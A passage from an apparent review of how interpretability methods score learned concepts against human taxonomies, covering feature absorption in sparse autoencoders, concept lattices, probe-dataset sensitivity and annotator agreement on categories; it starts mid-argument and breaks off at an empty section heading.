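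$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac13, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{blegg}} = 3\cdot\tfrac19 = \tfrac13$$

so the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is at right angles to "blegg", as the prediction requires. (The critique adds the vectors instead of averaging them. That gives 1 and 3, so this particular relation fails, but averaging restores it.) The result depends only on a being one of the tokens in the larger group. It has nothing to do with meaning.

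Park and colleagues used two controls for such effects. In the weaker one, they replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this contrast is largely trivial. If two unrelated vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is −0.71, because $\mathbf{v}$ appears in both. A random parent would therefore give a cosine far from 0 even in a model that had learned nothing.

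The other control is more convincing. With shuffled unembeddings the cosine stayed near 0, as the blegg example predicts, because the words used for "mammal" were still among those used for "animal". The team then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the smaller set was no longer fully contained in the larger one. The shuffled cosine moved to about −0.2, while the unshuffled cosine stayed near 0. That gap depends on which words have similar meanings, and the critique's argument about high dimensions doesn't explain it.

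It is less clear what the match with WordNet reveals about the model, because a model could get it from word statistics without any special mechanism for is-a links. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the more WordNet links separate two words, the less often they appear near each other in text, with a roughly exponential decline. Word vectors they built from that fitted curve alone, without a language model, reproduced the near-right angles. They also sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and predicted the main directions along which the words' vectors should differ. For organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's unembeddings fitted these predictions much better with the original labels than with shuffled ones, so the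 match with WordNet is real.

An evaluator therefore needs to score a wrong hierarchy alongside the right one, and the two should differ only in meaning. The evaluator can do this by shuffling the words while keeping the shape of the tree and the size of each group. Swapping in a random parent also changes the arithmetic. This control matters for the penguin model because its high scores, 0.83 and 0.90, are exactly what any tree gets if it puts one of the four species by itself and the other three together.

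The same control would help with tests that use only distance in the tree. *Contrastive Concept Importance* removes the two concepts that matter most for telling, say, a beagle from an English foxhound, then compares the effect on that choice with the effect on a broader one, such as dogs against everything else. When the second class is further from "beagle" in WordNet, the removal affects the narrow choice more and the broad one relatively less. The paper doesn't repeat the test with a shuffled tree or one based on another relation, such as visual similarity, so the result may not be specific to WordNet's arrangement.

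### Feature absorption

Penguin's proper place is debatable, but some parent categories are beyond dispute, such as "words that start with S" for "short". *A Is for Absorption* (David Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used first-letter categories to test sparse autoencoders trained on language models. A linear classifier could identify a word's first letter from the model's activations, so the information was there. The team then looked for latents that also identified first letters. One appeared to fire on words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction already included the "starts with S" information.

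This is feature absorption, and sparse training encourages it. Suppose an autoencoder processes 100 words that start with S, ten of which are "short". If the S latent fires on all 100 and the "short" latent fires on its ten, there are 110 activations. If the S latent skips "short" and the "short" latent also encodes the initial S, there are only 100, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training favours fewer activations, so it favours the second arrangement. TopK training creates a similar incentive, because skipping one latent leaves room for another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve it. In a milder form, the parent latent still fires but too weakly.

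Absorption can look like a disagreement about categories. Suppose an autoencoder has correct "bird" and "fish" latents, but its "animal" latent doesn't fire on penguin because a penguin latent fires instead. The evaluator links one latent under another whenever the first fires only where the second does. "Bird" then no longer goes under "animal", because "bird" fires on penguin and "animal" doesn't, while robin goes directly under both. Five of the six resulting edges are in the reference, so edge precision and recall are both 0.83, the same as for the model that groups penguin with the fish. But ancestor precision is 1.0 and ancestor recall is 0.80. Low ancestor recall with perfect ancestor precision is therefore a reason to look for absorption before concluding that the model groups animals differently.

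Later designs try to prevent the problem by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small autoencoder to each latent of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, following the geometry that Park's team described. The lower latents can fire only when the upper one does, so a "corgi" latent can't replace the "dog" latent it belongs to. Trained on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B, the combined model reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK autoencoder. However, the upper latents still form an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so one of them could absorb words from another.

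Some of the built-in links are also not is-a links. One upper latent fires on text about marriage, and the latents beneath it cover marriage, engagement and divorce. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, so an evaluator who scored that link against WordNet would count it as wrong, even though the grouping makes sense by topic.

### Concept lattices

A tree allows each category only one parent. Even WordNet breaks this rule, so Nava and Wyart had to discard some of its links to obtain a tree. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) instead proposes a concept lattice, a network in which a group can have several parents. Each human category can also correspond to several latents, and each latent to several categories.

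To build one, start with any group of examples and list the latents that fire on all of them. Then collect every example on which all those latents fire. If this returns the original group, the group and its latents form a node in the lattice. Smaller groups go beneath larger ones that contain them. Suppose an autoencoder has perfect latents for "animal", "bird", "fish" and "sea animal". The four species then give these nodes:

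| Examples | Latents that fire on all of them |
|---|---|
| robin, penguin, salmon, shark | animal |
| robin, penguin | animal, bird |
| penguin, salmon, shark | animal, sea animal |
| salmon, shark | animal, sea animal, fish |
| penguin | animal, sea animal, bird |

The bottom node is empty because no species activates all four latents. Penguin now sits beneath both the birds and the sea animals. Robin has no node of its own, because penguin activates every latent that robin does.

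Ancestor scores still work on a lattice, but its extra links count as errors when the reference is a tree. This lattice contains all ten correct pairs from the bird-and-fish reference, plus five that involve "sea animal". Its recall is 1.0, but its precision is only 0.67, lower than the 0.90 of the model that grouped penguin with the fish. An evaluator who looked only at precision would prefer that model, despite its mistake, to one that had every correct link and some additional true ones.

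Zhang and colleagues also suggest finding absorption by listing what the known hierarchy implies, for example that a latent for "animal" must fire on penguins, and flagging each case where the activations don't match. This still requires a human hierarchy that the evaluator trusts and some tolerance for errors, since one mislabelled example is enough to break a rule that a latent must fire on every member of a category.

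The paper distinguishes three strengths of match between a human category and a unit, which is a set of latents that counts as active only when all of them fire. Klotz and colleagues instead count a set as active when any of its latents fires.

- Detection requires only perfect recall, so the living-things latent detects "animal".
- Separation requires perfect precision as well.
- Approximation requires the unit's region of activation space to fit tightly around the category, so that it also excludes inputs unlike any in the data.

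Whether separation is possible depends on how the examples lie in activation space. In the simplest autoencoders, a latent's boundary is flat, so a single latent can separate a category only if a flat surface divides that category from everything else. A unit can enclose a category from several sides, so it can separate one that other categories surround, but its region cannot have dents or gaps. If land birds such as robins lay between penguins and sharks in activation space, no unit could separate "sea animal", however many latents it had. Approximation requires the category itself to have no dents. These results establish when a suitable unit could exist, not whether training will produce it.

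Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial points in two dimensions, a far simpler setting than a language model. For a cluster that a single latent could not separate, F1 rose from 0.41 with one latent to 0.85 with four. For a cluster that overlapped three others, the best approximation in the same type of autoencoder reached an F1 of only 0.63.

They also checked whether matches hold in both directions. For each category they found the best unit, then asked which category that unit matched best. It was a different category 69% of the time in the smallest autoencoders included in this comparison, and 10% of the time in the largest. For overlapping categories, the two directions disagreed 20% to 31% of the time even in the largest autoencoders. The two directions always agreed when the F1 score was above 0.8, but disagreed 81% of the time when it was between 0.2 and 0.4. The best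 available unit for "animal" may score in that lower range, and such a unit will often match another category better. The paper does not yet offer a rigorous lattice account of when the two directions agree.

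## How much does the verdict depend on the list chosen?

Every score described so far takes the list of categories as given, but the list can change the result in three ways. It can leave out a concept. If "shop window" is missing, a neuron that responds to shop windows will get some other label or none. Its categories can also be at the wrong level of detail, for example if it offers only "animal" for a neuron that responds to birds. Finally, the example pictures for each category matter, because two datasets can both label dogs but contain very different pictures of them.

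### One classifier, two probe datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same image network twice, using a different collection of labelled images each time. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". The two collections are ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of Broden, so a researcher could reasonably have picked either.

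The first test used a simple method that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts in an image. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal.

Network Dissection's neuron labels were equally unstable. The table shows some of the labels, with the IoU in brackets.

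| Neuron | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The paper's main text says that 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels. Its appendix says 69 and lists them all, so 69 is probably right. Either count depends on a judgment about which labels are close. The 69 include two neurons whose labels changed from "car" to "bus", but exclude one whose label changed from "runway" to "airplane".

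Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so both labels could be correct. The team found that only seven of the 69 neurons also passed the 0.04 threshold for their other label. This check probably misses some cases, because the two datasets name some objects differently. For example, all nine neurons in this group that were labelled "bus" using Pascal score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20k, where the label is "autobus".

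The method's cut-off probably adds to the instability. It always marks the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations in whichever dataset the researcher uses. If that dataset has hardly any horses, the activations marked for a horse neuron will include responses to other things.

The third method was TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations. For each of 32 concepts, the team compared the direction learned from ADE20k with the one learned from Pascal. The 32 cosine similarities in the appendix average 0.0875, which matches the paper's figure (0.087) but not its text (0.078). Two random directions with 512 entries, the size of this layer, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. On average, the two directions for a concept are therefore only a little more alike than chance, though the similarity is clearly above chance for "ceiling" (0.27) and "person"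 (0.25).

Even so, both sets of directions worked well on images from their own dataset. An image containing the concept scored higher than one without it about 92% of the time with ADE20k and 88% with Pascal. Many different directions can evidently pick out sofas, and which one the researcher finds depends on the examples. A good score on the probe dataset therefore doesn't show that the network uses that direction.

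The pictures in Pascal and ADE20k differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how much this matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the network's features and retrained only its last layer on each dataset, with the network's own predictions as the target. The retrained layer agreed with the original on 76% of images for ADE20k and 64% for Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on what any concept-based explanation built from those images could account for.

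They advise researchers to choose probe images that resemble the network's training data. However, they tested each method on only one network, and they admit the advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining a prediction as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the bathtub" assumes that the network learned to recognise toilets and bathtubs and used them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested whether such concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They used normalised average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 for Broden's concepts and 37.5 for the scene classes. For the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011, it was 2.3 for the attributes and 65.9 for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and its five main explanatory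 concepts all scored lower, from 39.9 for "toilet" to 9.6 for "screen door".

The comparison is slightly uneven because the scene scores come from a network trained on those scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on another network's features, some trained on little more than ten positive examples. Scarce labels may explain part of the gap. But if a network can't recognise a screen door reliably, a screen door is unlikely to be why it classifies a scene as a bathroom, and the method may have found only a correlation.

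A longer list of concepts improves coverage, but people may not be able to use it. In one study, 125 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk were asked to tick the concepts they saw in a photograph, then use the explanations to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images of each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people found | Correct guesses |
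|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

Among participants offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. The authors conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, whereas Network Dissection draws on all 1,197 concepts in Broden. The limit is based mostly on these preferences, since people guessed about as well with 32 concepts as with 8. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the authors expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

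### A segmentation model in place of annotators

Broden is used so widely because marking concepts pixel by pixel is expensive. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, hand that work to an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which divides an image into regions and labels them with any words the user supplies. Their method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a list of words and sorts it into subsets by granularity, such as bird species and bird parts.
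2. For each subset, the segmentation model gives every pixel of the probe images the word that fits best.
3. An algorithm splits each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest.
4. For each range, a search looks for the combination of up to three words, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that has the highest IoU with the neuron. A label might be "(cat OR dog) AND brown".

They compared the results with those from human annotation on 512 neurons of a scene classifier, using ADE20k images.

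| Activation range | IoU, human annotation | IoU, segmentation model | Labels in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Strongest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are close, and four other segmentation models gave broadly similar ones. But each IoU column measures overlap with its own set of regions, so the higher scores in the stronger ranges don't show that the segmentation model marks objects more accurately than people do.

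The benefit is clearer where no suitable annotations exist. In a network that identifies bird species, explanations based on ADE20k's images and human labels described some neurons as "pool table" or "car", which have nothing to do with birds. With bird photographs and a list of bird words, the IoU in the strongest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a survey of 100 people, the average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 out of 5.

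The survey also shows that people have trouble noticing when a label has the wrong level of detail. An older kind of segmentation model, limited to a fixed list, labelled neurons "bird" even though many of the regions raters saw were only heads or wings. Raters still gave its labels 3.22 for having the right level of detail, almost the same as the new method's 3.27. Raters who see only a neuron's strongest inputs also miss labels that are too broad.

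### Where the two sets of labels diverge

In the strongest range, 44% of the labels differed between human and machine annotation. Some differences were plain errors, such as vertical tanks that the segmentation model labeled as arcade machines. More often, the two labels were different names for the same thing or related things, such as "CD player" and "video player" for one neuron.

To find out how often granularity caused label conflicts, La Rosa and Gilpin located each ADE20k concept in WordNet and searched for an ancestor that covered both conflicting labels. They replaced the labels with that ancestor, reran the segmentation and repeated the process until they found no more useful ancestors. Three rounds reduced the 150 concepts to 101.

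Granularity affected 12% of the concepts. Of these, 4% could be merged using WordNet, and the other 8% were concepts such as "mountain" and "hill" that occurred together in more than three quarters of the relevant images. A further 17% occurred together in more than half of the images, and 19% did so rarely or never. The paper attributes these last two groups to gaps in the word list. By this estimate, these gaps cause about three times as much disagreement as granularity.

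That ratio depends partly on WordNet, which has no suitable common ancestor for "cushion" and "pillow". The authors also ruled out ancestors they considered too general, including "container" and "piece of furniture". If they had accepted these, WordNet could have merged more labels, and the share due to granularity would probably have been higher.

### What the researcher still decides

The new method removes most of the annotation work, and a researcher can add a missing concept by typing a word. One neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20k has no label for either, so both methods gave it related labels such as "trade name". With the missing words added, the neuron's label included them and its IoU rose.

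Someone still has to write the list, and in this case the authors extended it after looking at the neuron. They argue that a bad suggestion does no harm, because the search discards any word that fits worse than the existing ones. But each added word is another chance of a lucky match, just as each extra latent is in a large dictionary. An evaluator who adds words until the score improves would need to test the final label on images that weren't used to choose it.

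The segmentation model's training also affects the result. The model must label every pixel with a word from the list, so an object with no suitable word gets a wrong one. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same subset of the list, each cat gets only one of those labels, and which one depends on the training data. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend keeping different levels of granularity in separate subsets. Adding a word can also change the regions assigned to other words. These models learned mostly from objects, so they recognise abstract features such as patterns poorly, even though some neurons respond to patterns.

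CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method, has a similar limit. It compares a neuron's activations with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images, but the user must still provide the list of words.

### Lists written by language models

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to write the list, particularly for concept bottleneck models. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher asks for the most important features for recognising each class, such as goldfish, then removes near-duplicates and merges the answers. Lists from repeated runs overlapped only moderately and differed in wording and granularity.

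This variation may not affect accuracy much. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same prompt five times to get concepts for classifying videos, and test accuracy changed only moderately between the lists. But *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with a linear concept layer stayed accurate when random words, or even strings that aren't words, replaced concepts written by GPT-3. If nonsense works as well as sensible concepts, stable accuracy across five lists is little evidence that any of them describes what the model does.

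In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which a fixed rule tells apart by their body parts, so they knew which concepts were relevant. They then trained concept bottleneck models with five concept lists. The table gives accuracy before and after they replaced every predicted concept with its true value.

| Concept list | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
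|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would find in the training sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Only the true list beat an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%. The annotator's list failed because its foot concepts were too specific. The rule uses whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat, but feet come in ten shapes and the training sample contained only six. The list had an entry for each of those six but none for "pointed". In the test set, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes, so every foot concept was false for them. Even with all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

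With the three automated lists, correcting the concepts made the models worse. The team traced this to information hidden in the exact size of the concept predictions. When they rounded a model's own predictions to yes or no, which changed none of its answers about the concepts, accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on something other than the named concepts. The lists weren't the only difference, though. In those three cases the team also used a variant of the model designed for machine-made concepts.

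One alternative is to draw the list from the data. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) compared concepts taken from an image model's representations with two other lists, one written by a language model and the other a core set of WordNet concepts. The data-driven list gave the highest average accuracy on three image collections, although accuracy has the weakness just described.

A language model can also propose labels that aren't on the original list and revise them. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) start with ten of ImageNet's 1,000 class names for each neuron, five that fit best and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another label, for ten rounds in all.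 On average, the highest-scoring label came from the language model for 25% of neurons. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

The score only measures how strongly a neuron responds to pictures of a label, so it doesn't penalize a label that is too narrow. A neuron for all birds could score just as well with "sparrow". The starting list also matters. For one neuron that responds to graduation attire, the ImageNet names on the list were unrelated to that concept, and the authors say this kept the loop from finding it. The method also fails when the generator can't draw a concept. The authors expect this problem in fields such as medical imaging.

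Coverage also limits language-model interpretability methods that choose the best-fitting phrase from a set of candidates. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared its method's results when the method proposed its own candidates with the results when the researchers included the correct phrase among the candidates. It identified missing candidates as a major bottleneck based on the gap between these results.

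## How far do people agree on which things belong together?

Even a complete list of categories at the right level of detail works as a reference only if people assign things to those categories in the same way. If one annotator files "penguin" under birds and another under sea animals, a latent that matches the first annotator's labels scores lower when the evaluator uses the second's. Researchers measure how often annotators disagree by giving several of them the same items and comparing their answers.

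### Agreement beyond chance

Like accuracy, the plain percentage of matching answers can mislead when one category is much more common than another. Suppose two annotators each go through 100 words and mark 20 of them as animals. They have 14 of these words in common, so they agree on those and on the 74 words that neither marked. That is 88% agreement. But two people who each marked 20 words at random would agree on about 68 of them, because both would mark a word 4% of the time and neither would mark it 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

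$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.88-0.68}{1-0.68} \approx 0.63$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had marked 50 of the 100 words and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It uses the same formula, but $p_o$ becomes the average share of annotator pairs who agree on an item. If two of three annotators agree, one of the three pairs matches, so the item's share is one third.

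### Choosing WordNet senses

WordNet lists several senses for most common words, and annotators have to choose the one that fits a given sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three professional lexicographers independently choose senses for 363 words in context. The three pairs of lexicographers agreed on 57.3%, 46.8% and 59.0% of the items, and all three agreed on 35.5%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.537.

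Often the sentence did not make clear which sense of a word was meant. In a report that "there was no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. They also disagreed about whether a quoted scientist who "says" something had spoken or written it.

The team chose hard items, taking from a benchmark of 4,917 those where the output of at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the existing label. Agreement on ordinary text should be higher. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) gives the usual figure for word senses as about 70%, but this comes from earlier work and is not directly comparable with the figure for these items. The lexicographers' screen also highlighted senses that had been chosen by an earlier annotation or a model, which may have drawn them towards the same answers.

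### Merging senses until people agree

The OntoNotes project treated low agreement as a fault in the categories and set out to repair them. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *OntoNotes*, describe the procedure for each word:

1. A linguist sorts the word's WordNet senses into broader groups and writes criteria for each group.
2. Two people use the groups to label 50 sentences.
3. If they agree on less than 90%, the linguist revises the groups and the test starts again.
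4. Once they reach 90%, annotation of the full text begins.

Annotators worked at least three times as fast with the merged senses. A program trained on those senses chose the right verb sense 86.3% of the time, about 10% better than earlier results on the original senses.

The verb "drive" has 22 senses in WordNet, and the published part of its OntoNotes grouping puts 18 of them into four groups. One group, "force to a position or stance", includes "drive a nail", "drive back the invaders" and "He drives me mad". If a latent fires only on the hammering sense, it could match one WordNet sense perfectly but would have perfect precision and poor recall when scored against the OntoNotes group. An evaluator might conclude that the autoencoder had split a single concept, even though the poor recall came from the linguist's decision to merge several concepts into one group.

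High agreement therefore can't show that the groups are the right ones. Merging all 22 senses into one would produce 100% agreement without distinguishing any of the word's meanings. Kappa would be undefined in this extreme case, because chance agreement would also be 100%, but the 90% threshold is a plain percentage, so the merged sense would pass. Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. In *OntoNotes*, a later paper on the same corpus, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) identified possible mistakes of this kind with a program that assigns word senses.

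Philippov and colleagues tested how much of the rise in agreement from merging word senses comes simply from having fewer categories. They took the lexicographers' existing answers and counted two senses as the same if a coarser list merged them. With their own list, which the company Glite made for a learners' dictionary, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of items instead of 35.5%, and kappa rose by 0.203. When the team merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the same number and sizes of groups, kappa rose by 0.093 on average and never by as much as with the real list. So a little under half of the gain in kappa came from having fewer categories, and the rest came from merging the senses that experts confuse.

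The team also scored the same answers with three public lists. The last column gives the average accuracy of three leading language models on the 307 items that kept a label after review.

| List of senses | Average groups per word | Fleiss's kappa | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, original senses | 5.50 | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Coarse Sense Inventory | 4.40 | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| Glite | 3.34 | 0.740 | 87.0% |
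| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Fewer groups don't always mean more agreement. WordNet Domains, which sorts senses by subject area, has the fewest groups per word and the lowest kappa of the four coarse lists. Part of the gap comes from the chance correction, which is larger for lists whose categories apply to many words. But agreement clearly also depends on which senses are merged.

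### Bird attributes

Only one paid worker labelled the attributes of each bird photograph in CUB-200-2011, so no one can calculate how well two workers agree on the same photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which made these labels a standard test for concept bottleneck models, notes that the workers were not birding experts. Some might call a belly red that others would call rufous, a reddish brown.

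The paper's remedy was a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs carry the label "black wings", all of them get it. The procedure drops any attribute that fewer than ten species have after the vote, which reduces the list from 312 attributes to 112. Later work adopted the same labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the vote improves overall performance but can make models less fair in some cases.

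Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the workers' original ones. They matched for about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Restricting the comparison to labels the workers felt certain about removed almost half of the pairs and raised the match only to 84%, so careless guessing is not the main cause. The team identifies three others:

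- Many attributes are not visible in a given photograph. A bird's legs may be hidden, for example, but the voted label still records their colour.
- The vote erases variation within a species, such as differences between males and females.
- Some workers marked attributes of parts that the photograph doesn't show.

The 82% also overstates how much people agree, because some matches would occur by chance. If the voted labels and the workers each marked a fifth of the attributes as present, as in the animal example, they would match 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.44.

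Voting also changes what a high score means. Suppose 40% of a species' photographs show a red breast, all of them males. After the vote, no bird of that species has the label, so a latent that correctly detects red breasts loses precision because each of those detections counts as a false positive. A model that recognises the species and ignores the breast gets every label right. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can only get well above 82% accuracy on the voted labels by inferring attributes from the species. When they trained classifiers on the workers' original labels alone, the best one identified the species in 37.5% of test photographs. Widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%, so at least part of their accuracy probably comes from information other than those labels.

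### Photographs of people

ImageNet took its categories of people from WordNet, where a category only has to be a kind of some broader category. A philanthropist is a kind of person, but you can't tell from a photograph that someone is one. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviewed all 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet. Its criteria included whether a category was safe to use and how easily the word calls up a picture, which is known as imageability. It concluded that at most 158 should remain, because the others were unsuitable for visual recognition.

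A neuron's failure to match one of the other 2,674 categories is therefore no evidence against the neuron. The effect on existing evaluations is limited, though, because most use a set of 1,000 ImageNet classes with only three categories of people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), all of which passed the review.

### Which level comes naturally?

Annotators in these projects had to use a list that someone else had made. Psychologists have also studied the categories people use on their own, and found that many have no clear boundary. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On in-between cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions.

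Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, asked which level of a hierarchy people find most natural. They took 90 object names from nine three-level hierarchies, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Each of 200 students listed every attribute they could think of for nine of the names. The team counted an attribute for a name only if at least six of the 20 students given that name listed it.

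| Hierarchy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fish, trout, rainbow trout | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

For furniture, the number of shared attributes triples between the top and middle levels and then hardly grows. Rosch and colleagues call the level where this jump happens the basic level, the broadest level at which members still have a lot in common. They had expected it to be the middle level in every hierarchy, but "bird", at the top level, already had 11 shared attributes, so for these students the basic level was "bird" rather than "sparrow". "Tree" and "fish" behaved similarly.

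Rosch and colleagues checked that the lists did not merely reflect how people remember words by having two more participants describe 20 real or pictured examples of objects from each hierarchy. These participants produced almost the same attributes. The researchers take this as evidence that basic categories follow the structure of the world, where feathers tend to come with wings. They also acknowledge that a fish expert might have listed enough attributes of trout to move the basic level down.

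Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, in their own field, used narrower names as often as basic ones and sorted objects into narrower categories as fast as into basic ones. Students asked to label a model's "sparrow" latent may therefore answer "bird", while birdwatchers may name the species.

The preferred level also depends on the task. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, compared students at Northwestern University with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who know their local plants and animals well. The students rated how likely it was that, if all trout have enzyme X, all fish have it too. The Maya answered similar questions about diseases in animals they knew. Both groups were willing to generalise as far as categories like "trout" and "oak", but their confidence fell sharply beyond that. American students thus appear to treat "fish"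 as basic when they list what they know, and "trout" as basic when they predict something they don't know. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students rely on the names themselves, since "rainbow trout" includes the word "trout" but "trout" doesn't include the word "fish".

### Same things, different groups

People can also disagree about the basis for grouping, and changing the level of detail won't fix that. In 1997 Medin and colleagues asked three kinds of tree expert to sort the same trees. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers both sorted by the trees' physical features but weighted those features differently. Landscapers sorted by how people use the trees. But the landscapers did not rely on those groups when they reasoned about which trees would share a property, so a person may have categories that their sorting doesn't reveal.

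One person can also group the same foods in more than one way. Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for thought*, ran seven studies in which people named categories for foods, rated how well foods fitted them, and sorted foods into groups. People used both kinds of food, such as fruit and meat, and occasions for eating, such as breakfast. A bagel, for example, is both a bread and a breakfast food (Murphy and Ross, 1999, *Induction with cross-classified categories*). Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that even children of four and seven could put one food in both kinds of category.

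A latent that fires on bagels, cereal and eggs would score badly against a list of food kinds, and one that fires on bagels, rye and baguettes would score badly against a list of meals. A four-year-old can understand both groupings. Agreement statistics can also mislead, because kappa will be low if half the annotators sort by kind and half by occasion, even if agreement within each half is almost perfect.

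### How much people share across cultures

These differences are easy to exaggerate. In another 1997 study, López and colleagues had Itzaj Maya and American students sort the mammals of their own regions. Members of each group largely agreed, and both groups' hierarchies resembled the scientific one and departed from it in similar ways. The Itzaj drew finer distinctions and gave more weight to where and how animals live. Coley and colleagues report that differences within a culture, such as those between kinds of expert, are often more striking than differences between cultures. Atran, Estin and colleagues likewise describe a group's familiarity with nature as having a secondary effect on the preferred level.

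Later work by the same circle of researchers compared the groupings of Menominee, Maya and other American participants with evolutionary classifications. The correlation averaged about 0.75 at the level of oaks and robins and about 0.5 when the comparison also included broader groups. Some differences reflected appearance, as when the Itzaj grouped bats with birds.

A reference taxonomy of living things is therefore better supported at the level of "oak" than at the level of "animal" and its main divisions. A model that confuses oaks with trout is wrong by almost any human standard, but many people would themselves group bats with sparrows.

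### What disagreement does to a score

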